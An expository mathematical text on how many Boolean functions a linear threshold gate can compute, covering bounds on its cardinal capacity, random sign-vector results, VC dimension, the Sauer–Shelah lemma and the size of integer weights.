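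A two-input gate with weights chosen from −1, 0 and 1 and a threshold chosen from −1, 0, 1 and 2 has 36 possible settings. These settings produce all 14 threshold functions that real weights and thresholds can produce, but gates with more inputs need larger integers.

The number of functions is finite because the gate has finitely many possible input points. If a two-input gate could receive any point in the plane, it could compute infinitely many functions, because moving its line even slightly would change the labels of some points.

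## Why the true number is close to that limit

The region count limits the cardinal capacity to about n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits. To show that the true value is close to this limit, we must prove that many different threshold functions exist. A short argument shows that the capacity is at least about n²/2 bits. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that the leading term is n², and in September 2026 that the gap between the capacity and the limit shrinks to zero as n grows.

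### Adding one input at a time

The argument that splits a set of binary vectors by one coordinate also gives a lower bound for the whole cube. Take a threshold function g of n − 1 inputs and add an nth input with weight wₙ. The gate still computes g on the half of the cube where the new input is 0. On the other half it has a second threshold, θ − wₙ, and sliding this past the 2^(n−1) weighted sums gives 2^(n−1) + 1 different functions. Therefore

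T_n ≥ (2^(n−1) + 1) · T_(n−1).

Multiplying these factors together gives log₂ T_n > 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

The lower bounds of the 1960s were no better than this to leading order. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (Irmatov, 2020) lists two from 1965. Muroga proved that log₂ T_n is at least 0.33048n², and Yajima and Ibaraki improved the bound to n(n − 1)/2 + 8 for n ≥ 6. The recursion also gives the second bound if we start from the exact count for six inputs, which is more than 2²³.

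The recursion misses about half the bits because it uses only one choice of weights for each g. Other weights in the same region can put the sums in a different order, and sliding the second threshold past them then gives different functions. With three inputs we can count everything it misses. The recursion gives each of the 14 two-input functions five extensions, for a total of 70. The true numbers are larger:

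- A constant function has 14 extensions. An extreme threshold keeps the first half constant whatever the weights are, so the second half can be any threshold function of two inputs.
- The function x₁ has seven, because w₂ can be positive or negative. Each sign gives five functions, and three of them are the same for both signs. The other functions that copy or negate one input also have seven.
- AND has six. Both weights must be positive, but either can be the larger, so the second half can be x₁ or x₂ as well as AND, OR or a constant. The other seven ANDs and ORs, with or without negations, also have six.

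The total is 2 · 14 + 4 · 7 + 8 · 6 = 104, which is T₃. The loss grows with n. From eight inputs to nine, the true capacity increases by 13 bits, but the recursion accounts for only 8 of them.

### At least as many regions as intersections

Zuev removed the factor of two in 1989. The proof in Zuev's *Combinatorial-probability and geometric methods in threshold logic* (1991) uses the lemma that any finite set of hyperplanes divides space into at least as many regions as the hyperplanes have distinct intersections. An intersection here is the non-empty set of points common to some of the hyperplanes, and the whole space counts as the intersection of none of them.

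*Logarithmic asymptotics for polynomial threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) gives a short version of Zuev's proof, which adds the hyperplanes one at a time. With no hyperplanes, there is one region and one intersection. Suppose the lemma holds for every smaller set, in any number of dimensions, and add a hyperplane H.

- As in the region count, H adds one region for each piece into which the old hyperplanes divide it.
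- Every new intersection lies inside H, and is an intersection of the traces that the old hyperplanes leave on H. The number of intersections therefore increases by at most the number of distinct intersections within H.
- The traces are themselves a smaller set of hyperplanes in the space H. By assumption they make at least as many pieces as they have intersections.

So each new hyperplane adds at least as many regions as intersections, which proves the lemma.

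A gate outputs 0 on the all-zero input exactly when θ > 0. We can then rescale the weights and threshold so that θ = 1, leaving an n-dimensional space of weights. Each of the other 2^n − 1 input vectors defines a hyperplane in this space, where the weights of the vector's 1-entries add up to 1. Each region between the hyperplanes corresponds to one threshold function that outputs 0 on the all-zero input. Negating the output pairs these functions with those that output 1 on that input, so T_n is twice the number of regions.

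For two inputs, the hyperplanes are the lines w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 1. They divide the plane into seven regions and have seven intersections: the plane itself, three lines and three points. The lemma is exact here and gives T₂ = 14.

For three inputs there are seven planes. They make 52 regions, half of T₃ = 104, but have only 40 intersections: the whole space, 7 planes, 21 lines and 11 points. The lemma therefore gives only T₃ ≥ 80. Seven planes contain 35 triples, so they could meet in as many as 35 points, but the symmetry of the cube prevents most of these. Six triples correspond to corners that are coplanar with 000, and the three planes in each of these triples have no common point. Another 24 come from the six rectangles that avoid 000. The four planes for each rectangle's corners all pass through one point, so its four triples give one point instead of four. The remaining five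 triples each give a separate point, which brings the total to 11.

### Corners that span no others

The five triples are what Baldi and Vershynin call good sets. Here, a set of k nonzero corners is good if the corners are linearly independent and the smallest flat set through them contains no other corner. The intersection of the k corresponding hyperplanes then lies in those k hyperplanes and no others. Different good sets therefore have different intersections, and T_n is at least twice the number of good sets.

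There are C(2^n − 1, k) ways to choose k corners, or about nk − log₂(k!) bits. If nearly all sets of n corners were good, the resulting lower bound would match the upper bound from the region count. Each reduction of k by one lowers the bound by about n − log₂ n bits. Later improvements in the lower bound came from proving that almost all sets of k corners are good for k closer and closer to n.

Good sets are easier to study as random vectors. We replace every 0 in an input vector by −1, append a 1 to stand for the threshold, and reverse all the signs with probability 1/2. This turns a random corner into a random sign vector (a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1) in D = n + 1 dimensions. An extra corner in the flat set becomes an extra sign vector in the span of the chosen ones (the set of all their linear combinations). We want to know how often the span of r random sign vectors contains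 a sign vector other than those r vectors and their negatives.

The simplest way to get an extra sign vector is to combine three vectors, as in u + v − w. Every entry of this combination is 1 or −1 unless u and v agree in some position and w differs. That happens with probability 1/4 in each position, so the combination is a sign vector with probability (3/4)^D. There are C(r, 3) ways to choose the three vectors and four ways to choose the signs, apart from reversing all of them, so the expected number of extra vectors of this kind is 4C(r, 3)(3/4)^D. On the cube, each one corresponds to a rectangle with three chosen corners, whose fourth corner is also an input vector.

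Odlyzko proved in 1988 that these triples are the main source of extra vectors, provided r is at most D − 10D/ln D. Irmatov (2024) repeats most of the argument in *On linear-combinatorial problems associated with subspaces spanned by {±1}-vectors*.

Suppose an extra sign vector is a linear combination of m of the vectors, with all coefficients non-zero. We write the m vectors as the rows of a table with D columns and choose m linearly independent columns. In these columns the combination can take at most 2^m different patterns of 1 and −1, and each pattern determines all m coefficients. With these coefficients, the combination must also equal 1 or −1 in every other column. By a lemma of Erdős, Littlewood and Offord, if a₁, …, a_m are non-zero, the sum ±a₁ ± … ± a_m with random signs takes any given value with probability at most C(m, ⌊m/2⌋)/2^m. Since both 1 and −1 are allowed, the probability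 for each remaining column is at most twice this. This bound is 5/8 for m = 5 and about 1.6/√m for large m.

The probabilities for the D − m remaining columns multiply. Their product must be small enough to offset the number of ways to choose the m vectors, the independent columns and the pattern, which can be as large as 2^(3D). When m is close to D, each remaining column contributes a factor of order 1/√D, so the proof needs on the order of D/ln D remaining columns. If r is closer to D than that, too few columns remain.

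Zuev combined this theorem with the region lemma. Using sets of about n − 10n/ln n corners, nearly all of which are good, Zuev showed that

log₂ T_n > n²(1 − 10/ln n)

for sufficiently large n. Together with the upper bound, this proves that log₂ T_n divided by n² tends to 1. The formula becomes useful only for enormous gates, however. Its right-hand side is negative until n exceeds about 22,000, and it overtakes n²/2 only at about 485 million inputs. Irmatov (1993), in *On the number of threshold functions*, reduced the constant from 10 to 7 and added a smaller correction.

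### Closing the remaining gap

Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi (1995) proved in *On the probability that a random ±1-matrix is singular* that the probability that a square matrix of random signs has linearly dependent rows decreases exponentially with the size of the matrix. The same methods extended Odlyzko's theorem to r ≤ D − C for some constant C. A subspace of dimension r can contain as many as 2^r sign vectors, but according to *On the number of Hadamard matrices via anti-concentration* (2018), Kahn and colleagues showed that a typical subspace spanned by r sign vectors contains only those vectors and their negatives.

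For the gate, good sets can now have n minus a constant number of corners. Since each missing corner costs at most n bits,

log₂ T_n = n² − n log₂ n + O(n),

where O(n) stands for an error of at most a constant times n. The capacity was then known to within a few bits per weight, but T_n itself was still uncertain by a factor exponential in n.

Xie removed this factor by proving that almost all sets of n corners are good. No larger set can be good, because D linearly independent vectors span the whole space, which contains every sign vector. If r is at most D − 1, the probability of an extra sign vector or a linear dependence is at most a constant times D^(−99). Any other fixed exponent could replace 99.

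The count follows from the region lemma. Nearly all of the C(2^n − 1, n) sets of n corners produce their own point in the smaller weight space, so at least that many regions exist, apart from a fraction of order n^(−99). The upper bound for this smaller space is larger than C(2^n − 1, n) by only a fraction of order n/2^n. Doubling both bounds gives

T_n = 2C(2^n − 1, n) · (1 + O(n^(−99))).

The cardinal capacity is therefore n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, with an error that tends to zero. For a gate with 1,000 inputs, the formula gives about 991,472 bits, or 991 per weight. The n² estimate is too high by about 8,500 bits, which is less than 1%.

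### How the proof handles n corners

Xie's proof has two main steps. The first shows that an extra sign vector would usually require certain determinants to have an enormous common factor, and the second shows that they rarely do.

Let v₁, …, v_(D−1) be random sign vectors, and suppose their span contains another sign vector v. Since all the entries are integers, there are integers a₁, …, a_(D−1) and a, with no common factor, such that

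a₁v₁ + … + a_(D−1)v_(D−1) + av = 0.

Xie first shows that, except with exponentially small probability, more than half of these integer coefficients are larger than e^(hD), where h is a positive constant. By the Littlewood–Offord argument, relations with only a few non-zero coefficients are unlikely. If at least half the coefficients are small, there are few enough possibilities for them that the combined probability of all such relations is also tiny.

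The proof requires the coefficient a of the extra vector v to be large. Adding v as another random column makes all the columns interchangeable, so a large coefficient is as likely to belong to v as to any other column. A span containing very many extra vectors could dominate the average, so Xie weights each case in inverse proportion to the number of extra vectors.

Let v₁, …, v_(D−1) be the columns of a matrix with D rows. Deleting one row leaves a square matrix, and the D choices of row give D determinants, all multiples of 2^(D−2). Solving the relation by determinants shows that a divides each determinant even after we divide out 2^(D−2). So an extra sign vector with a large a can exist only if all D determinants share a factor larger than e^(hD).

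The second step bounds the probability of such a factor by considering its possible prime divisors according to size.

- Primes up to a fixed power of D usually contribute only about log D to the logarithm of the common factor, far less than the hD required.
- A larger prime p divides all the determinants with probability of order 1/p², plus an exponentially small error. Added over all primes between a power of D and e^(δD), where δ is a small positive constant, these probabilities remain small.
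- Primes above e^(δD) are so large that only about log D of them can divide a determinant of this size. Xie rules them out using a converse of the Littlewood–Offord lemma, which describes the coefficients whose random signed sums take one value unusually often.

The bounds in this step produce the error of order D^(−99). Kalai, Linial and Odlyzko conjectured that the true failure rate is much smaller, with 4C(r, 3)(3/4)^D as its leading term for every r up to D − 1. Xie proves that the failure rate tends to zero over this whole range, but does not prove that it decreases exponentially at r = D − 1.

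### An earlier claim and proofs by a language model

Irmatov had already claimed in a 2020 paper that T_n ~ 2C(2^n − 1, n), meaning that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, along with a formula for the probability that a random sign matrix is singular. But Jain, Sah and Sawhney (2020) reported in *Singularity of discrete random matrices* that experts had found unresolved problems in that paper, including in its Theorem 3, and that Irmatov knew of them. In a 2024 paper, Irmatov claimed the full conjecture of Kalai, Linial and Odlyzko, but that paper relies on results from the earlier one. Xie could not see how the arguments in either paper lead to the stated formulas.

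Both formulas from 2020 are correct. Xie proved the one for T_n, and Hu, Song and Wu (2026) proved the other in *Sharp singularity asymptotics for discrete random matrices*. The second result is that an n × n matrix of random signs is singular with probability (2 + o(1))n²2^(−n), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. This is the probability that two rows or two columns are equal or opposite.

Xie also links to two ChatGPT conversations that contain proofs. One proves the formula for T_n with an error that tends to zero at an unspecified rate. The other proves a conjecture of Kahn and colleagues that r random sign vectors in n dimensions, where r is at most n − 1, are linearly dependent with probability close to 2C(r, 2)2^(−n), almost always because two of them are equal or opposite. Hu and colleagues' result covers the remaining case, r = n.

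### Memories without false ones

Odlyzko's theorem answered a question from research on memory networks. In a Hopfield network, n units each have the state 1 or −1, and a memory is a sign vector that the network should return to when it starts from a damaged copy. Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus proposed a way to store r memories by using the projection onto their span. To analyse it, Kanter and Sompolinsky assigned every state x the energy

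E(x) = −n/2 + ½ · (distance from x to the span of the memories)².

The states of lowest energy are exactly the sign vectors in the span. These include the memories and their negatives, but any other sign vector in the span is a false memory. For example, three memories u, v and w produce a false memory whenever u + v − w is a sign vector.

By Xie's theorem, a network of n units can store n − 1 random memories with no false memories of this kind, with probability tending to 1 as n grows. Kahn and colleagues had already proved this for up to n − C memories, for some constant C. With n linearly independent memories, the span is the whole space, so all 2^n states have the lowest energy.

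The theorem identifies the states of lowest energy but does not guarantee that the network can recover a memory from a damaged copy. The squared distance to the span, averaged over all states, is n − r. With n − 1 memories, the average state is therefore only half a unit above the minimum energy of −n/2. The energy surface is almost flat, so the network may have only a weak tendency to correct a damaged memory.

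### Comparison with the exact counts

The known values of T_n don't yet show the formula becoming accurate. It overestimates log₂ T_n by 4.4 bits at seven inputs, 5.5 at eight and 6.4 at nine. Xie's theorem can't be used to find the number of inputs at which this trend reverses, because its error term contains an unspecified constant.

The rectangles on the cube give an estimate. If we choose n corners at random, the expected number of triples that are three corners of a rectangle is 3C(n, 3)(3/4)^n. This is the conjectured failure rate with r = n and D = n + 1. For nine inputs it is about 19, so a typical set of nine corners is far from good. The expected number peaks at about 21 for 11 and 12 inputs and first falls below 1 at 35. At 40 inputs it is 0.3, and most sets of n corners are likely to be good only from about this size.

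Sets that are not good still contribute something to T_n, so we can roughly estimate how much the formula for T_n overestimates it. In the three-dimensional cube, a rectangle that avoids 000 has four triples, which account for three regions of the smaller weight space instead of four. If every rectangle multiplies a set's contribution by 3/4 in this way, and rectangles occur independently with expected number λ, then the formula is too large by a factor of e^(λ/4).

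| Inputs, n | Expected rectangles, λ | Estimated excess (bits) | True excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 18.9 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 20.9 | 7.5 | unknown |
| 20 | 10.8 | 3.9 | unknown |
| 30 | 2.2 | 0.8 | unknown |
| 35 | 0.83 | 0.30 | unknown |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.11 | unknown |

The estimate is close to the exact counts, though this may be partly luck, since 19 rectangles among nine corners must overlap heavily and so cannot be independent. By this estimate, the formula is still about 23% too high at 35 inputs and 8% too high at 40. For ten inputs, the estimated excess is 7.3 bits, which would put log₂ T₁₀ at about 72.

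## The VC dimension and the Sauer–Shelah lemma

It takes only a few lines of algebra to prove that the VC dimension is n + 1, but mathematicians did not prove until 1989 that the cardinal capacity grows like n².

### A set of n + 1 inputs that the gate shatters

The weighted sum is 0 for the all-zero input vector and wᵢ for the vector whose only 1 is in position i. We can therefore choose the labels of these n + 1 vectors one at a time.

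- Set the threshold to −1/2 if the all-zero vector should get label 1, and to 1/2 if it should get label 0.
- Set wᵢ to 1 if the vector with its 1 in position i should get label 1, and to −1 if it should get label 0.

Every label is correct because 1 is above both possible thresholds and −1 is below both. These 2^(n+1) settings produce all 2^(n+1) dichotomies, so the VC dimension is at least n + 1.

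Linear threshold gates with n inputs shatter any n + 1 points that do not all lie on one hyperplane. For any labeling of the points, we can require the weighted sum minus the threshold to be 1 at each point with label 1 and −1 at each of the others. This gives n + 1 linear equations in n + 1 unknowns, the n weights and the threshold, and they always have a solution because the points do not all lie on one hyperplane.

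### Radon's theorem

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Radon's theorem says that any n + 2 points in n-dimensional space split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. *Support vector machines and Radon's theorem* (Adams, Farnell and Story, 2020) proves the theorem and derives the VC dimension from it.

For points x₁, …, x_(n+2), we look for numbers a₁, …, a_(n+2), not all zero, such that

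Σ aᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σ aᵢ = 0.

The first condition is one equation for each of the n coordinates, and the second adds one more. A system of n + 1 such equations in n + 2 unknowns always has a non-zero solution. Since the aᵢ add up to 0, some are positive and some are negative. Let P be the group of points with positive aᵢ, let Q be the group of all the others, and let c be the sum of the positive aᵢ. Moving the terms for Q to the other side and dividing by c gives

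Σ (aᵢ/c) xᵢ over P = Σ (−aᵢ/c) xᵢ over Q.

Both sides are weighted averages, so this point is in both convex hulls.

Now suppose that a gate gives every point in P the label 1 and every point in Q the label 0. Its weighted sum at the common point is an average of its values on P, which are all at least θ, and also an average of its values on Q, which are all less than θ. The sum cannot be both at least θ and less than θ, so no such gate exists. Gates with n inputs therefore shatter no set of n + 2 points, and their VC dimension is exactly n + 1.

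For the corners of the square, the relation is 00 + 11 = 10 + 01. The two diagonals cross at the centre, so no gate computes XOR or its complement. With three inputs, the five vectors 000, 100, 010, 001 and 111 satisfy 100 + 010 + 001 = 111 + 2 · 000, and the common point is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). So no gate outputs 1 on 100, 010 and 001 but 0 on 000 and 111.

When n + 2 points are in general position, there is exactly one way to split them into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. A hyperplane can separate any two finite groups whose convex hulls do not intersect, so the gate produces every labelling except the one given by that split and its negation. The gate therefore does not shatter these points, but it produces 2^(n+2) − 2 of the 2^(n+2) labellings. For two inputs, this is 14 out of 16.

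### Binary inputs, real inputs and the number of parameters

The VC dimension is n + 1 whether the inputs are binary or real, because the n + 1 inputs in the lower bound are corners of the cube and Radon's theorem, which gives the upper bound, applies to any real points. The cardinal capacity is finite for binary inputs but infinite when the inputs can be any real vectors.

The gate's VC dimension equals its number of adjustable parameters, n weights and one threshold, but the two are not equal for every class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a class of sine functions with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. Suppose a function with parameter c outputs 1 when sin(2πcx) is positive and 0 otherwise, and consider the inputs 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2^m. If c = b + 1/2 for a non-negative integer b, the label of 1/2^i is 1 exactly when the ith binary digit of b, counting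 from the right, is 0. A single parameter can therefore encode any labeling of arbitrarily many inputs, whereas the gate's n + 1 parameters, at any precision, can produce every labeling of at most n + 1 inputs.

### The lemma and its proof

The Sauer–Shelah lemma uses the VC dimension to limit the number of dichotomies of larger sets. If a class has VC dimension d, it produces at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

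dichotomies of any m inputs.

The lemma follows from the stronger statement that a family F of different labellings of m inputs shatters at least |F| sets of inputs. The empty set counts as shattered because it has only one labelling. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) credits this statement to Pajor, and *Weakly Radon-Nikodým Boolean algebras and independent sequences* (2016) gives a proof by induction on |F|, based on one from Gil Kalai's blog.

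- A family with one member shatters the empty set, so the statement holds for it.
- If F has two or more members, they disagree on some input x. Split F into F₀, whose members give x label 0, and F₁, whose members give it label 1. Both are smaller than F, so by assumption they shatter at least |F₀| and |F₁| sets.
- None of these sets contains x, because each half of the family gives x only one label.
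- If only one half shatters a set S, then F shatters S too, and we count it once.
- If both halves shatter S, then F shatters both S and the larger set formed by adding x to S, because every labelling of S occurs with either label for x. We count these as two sets.

F therefore shatters at least |F₀| + |F₁| = |F| sets. In a class with VC dimension d, every shattered set has at most d members, and m inputs have C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) subsets of that size or smaller. So |F| is at most this sum, which proves the lemma.

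For example, take three points a, b and c in order along a line. A gate can label them in six ways: 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. Splitting these labellings by the label of a gives two halves of three labellings each. Both halves shatter the empty set, {b} and {c}, so the whole family shatters these three sets and also the sets formed by adding a to each, which are {a}, {a, b} and {a, c}. These are the six sets required by the proof. The family also shatters {b, c}, which neither half does, so the total is seven.

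No bound that depends only on d and m can be smaller, because the class of all labellings with at most d 1s has exactly this size, and it shatters every set of d inputs and no larger set. *Standard monomials and extremal point sets* (2019) calls a family "shattering-extremal" if it shatters exactly as many sets as it has members. Every family that is closed under changing 1s to 0s is shattering-extremal.

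*VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) proves the lemma by linear algebra. The 2^m labellings of m inputs are the corners of an m-dimensional cube, and the proof uses polynomials on those corners. A polynomial that is zero at every labelling outside F but not at every labelling in F has degree at least m − d. So the values outside F determine any polynomial of degree at most m − d − 1. These polynomials form a space of dimension C(m, 0) + … + C(m, m − d − 1), so at least that many labellings lie outside F. F therefore contains at most C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) labellings.

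### Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Sauer, Shelah and Perles

Several people found the lemma independently and for different reasons. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) wanted to know when a single sample gives good estimates of the probabilities of many events at once. They introduced the growth function and proved that it either equals 2^m for every m or is at most m^k + 1, where k is the smallest number such that the class shatters no set of k points.

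Vapnik and Chervonenkis started with a gate that has real inputs and a threshold fixed at 1. They used hyperplanes to count its dichotomies, then showed that the same formula bounds the growth function of every class with finite VC dimension d. Their sum runs up to k, the smallest number such that the class shatters no set of k points. Since k = d + 1, their sum has one more term than the modern version. For the number of threshold functions of three Boolean inputs, it gives a bound of 219, while the modern sum gives 163.

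Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968. According to Bottou's *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, the announcement included the lemma but omitted the proof because space was limited. The journal received the full paper in May 1969.

Sauer published the sharper form in 1972. In a reply to Bottou, Sauer recalled that Paul Erdős had raised the question on a visit to Calgary, and that the proof took a few weeks at most. Shelah was working in mathematical logic when he wrote *A combinatorial problem; stability and order for models and theories* (1972). *On the density of sets of vectors* (1983) credits the result to Sauer and, independently, to Perles and Shelah.

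### From exponential to polynomial growth

For m ≥ d ≥ 1, the inequality for sums of binomial coefficients that we used with the region count gives a simpler form of the lemma:

C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d.

For fixed d, the number of dichotomies therefore grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d in m.

A gate with nine real inputs has VC dimension 10. The table compares its growth function with the bound from the lemma.

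| Number of inputs, m | All dichotomies, 2^m | Growth function of the gate | Sauer–Shelah bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 2,046 | 2,047 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,072 | 4,083 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 29,826 | 30,827 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 616,666 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 5.9 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 512 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |

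Each new input, up to the tenth, doubles the number of dichotomies the gate can produce. After that the growth slows, gradually at first. The gate can produce 91% of all dichotomies for 15 inputs, but only about one in 1,900 for 40 inputs. Doubling the number of inputs, m, squares the total number of dichotomies, 2^m, but for large m it multiplies the gate's growth function by only about 2⁹.

### Applying the lemma to the whole cube

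With m = 2^n and d = n + 1, the lemma gives

T_n ≤ C(2^n, 0) + C(2^n, 1) + … + C(2^n, n + 1).

For two inputs, the Sauer–Shelah bound is 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15, while counting regions gives 14. For three inputs, the bound is 163, counting regions gives 128, and the true value is 104.

By Pascal's rule, the bound from the lemma exceeds the region count by exactly C(2^n − 1, n + 1). For large n, the lemma's bound is about 2^n/(2(n + 1)) times the region count, which adds only about n − 1 − log₂(n + 1) bits to a total of order n². With 100 inputs, the lemma gives about 9,569 bits and the region count about 9,476. With nine inputs, the lemma gives 68.1 bits and the region count 63.4, while the true value is 57.0.

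The lemma is weaker because it uses only the VC dimension and the number of inputs. It must also hold for classes with no geometric structure, such as the class of all functions on the cube that output 1 on at most n + 1 input vectors. For nine inputs, that class has the same VC dimension as the gate but about 2,200 times as many functions.

One simple property of the gate accounts for the whole difference between the two bounds: negating the output of a threshold function gives another threshold function. Consider only the threshold functions that output 0 on the all-zero vector, which are half of the total. Suppose they shattered some n + 1 of the other input vectors. Their negations output 1 on the all-zero vector and would also produce every labelling of those n + 1 vectors. The gate would then shatter all n + 2 vectors, which is impossible. So this half of the class has VC dimension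 at most n on the other 2^n − 1 vectors, and the lemma gives

T_n/2 ≤ C(2^n − 1, 0) + C(2^n − 1, 1) + … + C(2^n − 1, n).

Doubling this gives exactly the bound from counting regions.

Neither bound accounts for the many corners of the cube that lie in common planes. Counting only the sets that the gate shatters partly corrects for this. With three inputs, the threshold functions that output 0 on 000 shatter the empty set, all 7 single nonzero vectors, all 21 pairs of them and 29 of the 35 triples. The other six triples are coplanar with 000. This makes 58 shattered sets, so by Pajor's statement there are at most 58 such functions, and T₃ is at most 116.

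### VC dimension and cardinal capacity in general

Let H be a class of functions on a finite set of inputs X, with VC dimension d ≥ 1. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d functions, and applying the lemma to all of X limits the size of H from above. Therefore

d ≤ log₂|H| ≤ d log₂(e|X|/d).

The class of all functions on X is at the lower end because it shatters X, so its VC dimension and cardinal capacity are both |X|. The half-intervals used by Maass and Turán in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models* (1992) are at the upper end. With the members of X numbered in order, each half-interval function outputs 1 on the first i members and 0 on the rest, for some i from 1 to |X|. These functions can label any one member after the first either way, but none labels a later member 1 and an earlier one 0, so the VC dimension is 1. The class contains |X| functions,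 so its cardinal capacity is log₂|X|.

The following table compares these classes with the gate when X has 512 members, as the Boolean cube does for nine inputs. The last column is the logarithm of the sum in the lemma, a slightly tighter bound than d log₂(e|X|/d).

| Class | VC dimension | Cardinal capacity (bits) | Most the lemma allows (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 512 | 512 | 512 |
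| Half-intervals | 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Threshold functions of nine inputs | 10 | 57.0 | 68.1 |

The cardinal capacity of the gate is about n times its VC dimension. Anthony points out that a ratio of order n is the largest possible on the cube X, where log₂|X| = n. With 100 inputs, the gate's cardinal capacity is 99% of the upper bound, in bits, from the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

The gate is near the upper end because most of its bits specify where the boundary between the labels lies. A half-interval is determined by the place where its labels change, which takes log₂|X| bits to specify. A gate's boundary is a hyperplane, and for large n nearly all of the gate's bits specify the n corners that fix the hyperplane's position. In the class of all functions, by contrast, each bit specifies the label of one input and gives no information about the others.

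The inequality also gives a lower bound on the VC dimension of a class when we know its size. Maass and Turán state this bound as d ≥ log₂(|H| − 1)/log₂|X|. For a gate with 100 inputs, the cardinal capacity of about 9,476 bits therefore implies a VC dimension of at least 95, close to the true value of 101.

Baldi and Vershynin apply the lemma to a set S of binary input vectors by treating each vector as a labelling of its n coordinates. If S shatters k coordinates, its vectors contain every pattern of 0s and 1s in those positions. Gates that give the other coordinates weight 0 then produce at least T_k dichotomies of S. A million different vectors of 100 coordinates must shatter some set of four coordinates, which guarantees at least 1,882 dichotomies. This is a poor bound for a single gate, which always has at least two million dichotomies of that many vectors, but the same argument works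 for networks of gates.

One class of functions can have a larger VC dimension than another but a smaller cardinal capacity. A Boolean function is monotone if switching an input on never changes the output from 1 to 0. Anthony notes that the monotone functions of n inputs have VC dimension C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), and that their cardinal capacity is close to the same number for large n. For four inputs, the VC dimension is 6, and the cardinal capacity is 7.4 bits because there are 168 monotone functions. The threshold functions of four inputs have a smaller VC dimension, 5, but a larger cardinal capacity, 10.9 bits.

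## Bits in the weights and examples that identify a function

A gate's weights determine its function, but writing them out can take many more bits than the cardinal capacity. Integer weights are enough for every threshold function, so the number of bits depends on how large the integers must be.

### How large the weights must be

Every threshold function of n inputs can be written with integer weights no larger than 2^(−n) · (n + 1)^((n+1)/2), which grows roughly like n^(n/2). Servedio's *Every Linear Threshold Function Has a Low-Weight Approximator* (2007) traces bounds of this kind to a 1961 paper by Muroga and colleagues. The proof is easiest with inputs written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a change that affects the threshold but not the weights.

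- Scale the weights and threshold so that the weighted sum differs from the threshold by at least 1 on every input vector. Among all such settings, choose one for which the difference is exactly 1 on as many input vectors as possible.
- These equalities determine the setting completely. If they left any freedom, we could move along the line of solutions until another input vector reached a difference of exactly 1.
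- We can therefore find the weights by solving n + 1 linear equations whose coefficients are all 1 or −1. Cramer's rule gives each weight as a ratio of two determinants, with the same denominator for all of them.
- Multiplying by the denominator leaves integers, which Hadamard's inequality limits to (n + 1)^((n+1)/2). All these determinants are multiples of 2^n, so we can divide by that too.

For nine inputs the bound is 195, and Kurz's enumeration showed that 110 is enough.

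Some functions need very large weights. A gate can compare two binary numbers of n/2 digits each by giving the digits of one number the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, and giving the digits of the other the negatives of those weights. This comparison requires weights as large as about 2^(n/2). Håstad's *On the size of weights for threshold gates* (1994) constructs a function whose required weights are much closer to the upper bound.

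Håstad's function has n = 2^m inputs, one for each string of m bits. Each subset of the m bit positions defines a parity pattern, a list of n signs that records whether each string has an even or odd number of 1s in those positions. The gate computes the inner product of its input vector with every pattern, in order of increasing subset size, and outputs the sign of the last nonzero one. The sign of a weighted sum of the inner products gives the same output if the coefficients grow fast enough.

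To show how fast the coefficients must grow, Håstad chose input vectors that have a large negative inner product with one pattern and a small positive one with the next. The output must be 1, so the next coefficient must be more than 2^(k−1) − 1 times the previous one to outweigh the negative term, where k is the size of the next subset. The average subset has (log₂ n)/2 members, so over n patterns the coefficients grow by a factor of about 2^((n log₂ n)/2 − n). For 1,024 inputs, Håstad's function needs a weight of at least 2^3752, and no linear threshold function needs one above 2^4102.

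Håstad's bound applies when n is a power of two. Alon and Vũ (2002), in *Anti-Hadamard matrices, coin weighing, threshold gates and indecomposable hypergraphs*, extended it to every n, so the largest necessary weight is n^((1/2 + o(1))n). They also showed that a hyperplane through n corners of the cube can pass within n^(−(1/2 + o(1))n) of another corner without touching it. Some gates' boundaries must lie inside such a gap, which requires very precise weights.

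### Why the weights take more bits than the function

Reserving enough space for the largest possible weights takes about (n²/2) log₂ n bits, which exceeds n² when n is large. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 4.2 million bits, compared with a cardinal capacity of about 1.04 million.

The extra bits are redundant, since there are about 2^((n²/2) log₂ n) integer settings of this size but fewer than 2^(n²) functions. The weights must be precise enough to fall within the narrowest regions of weight space, and at that precision a wide region contains an enormous number of settings that all compute the same function.

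Håstad remarks that a random point in weight space needs only O(n) bits per weight, and a short calculation gives a more exact figure of about n + 2 log₂ n. If the n weights and the threshold form a random point on the unit sphere, and the inputs are again −1 and 1, the weighted sum for any one input vector falls within δ of the threshold with probability less than δ. For δ = 2^(−n)/n, the probability that this happens for at least one of the 2^n input vectors is less than 1/n. Rounding the weights and threshold to that many bits each changes the difference between the weighted sum and the threshold by at most δ, so it usually leaves every output unchanged.

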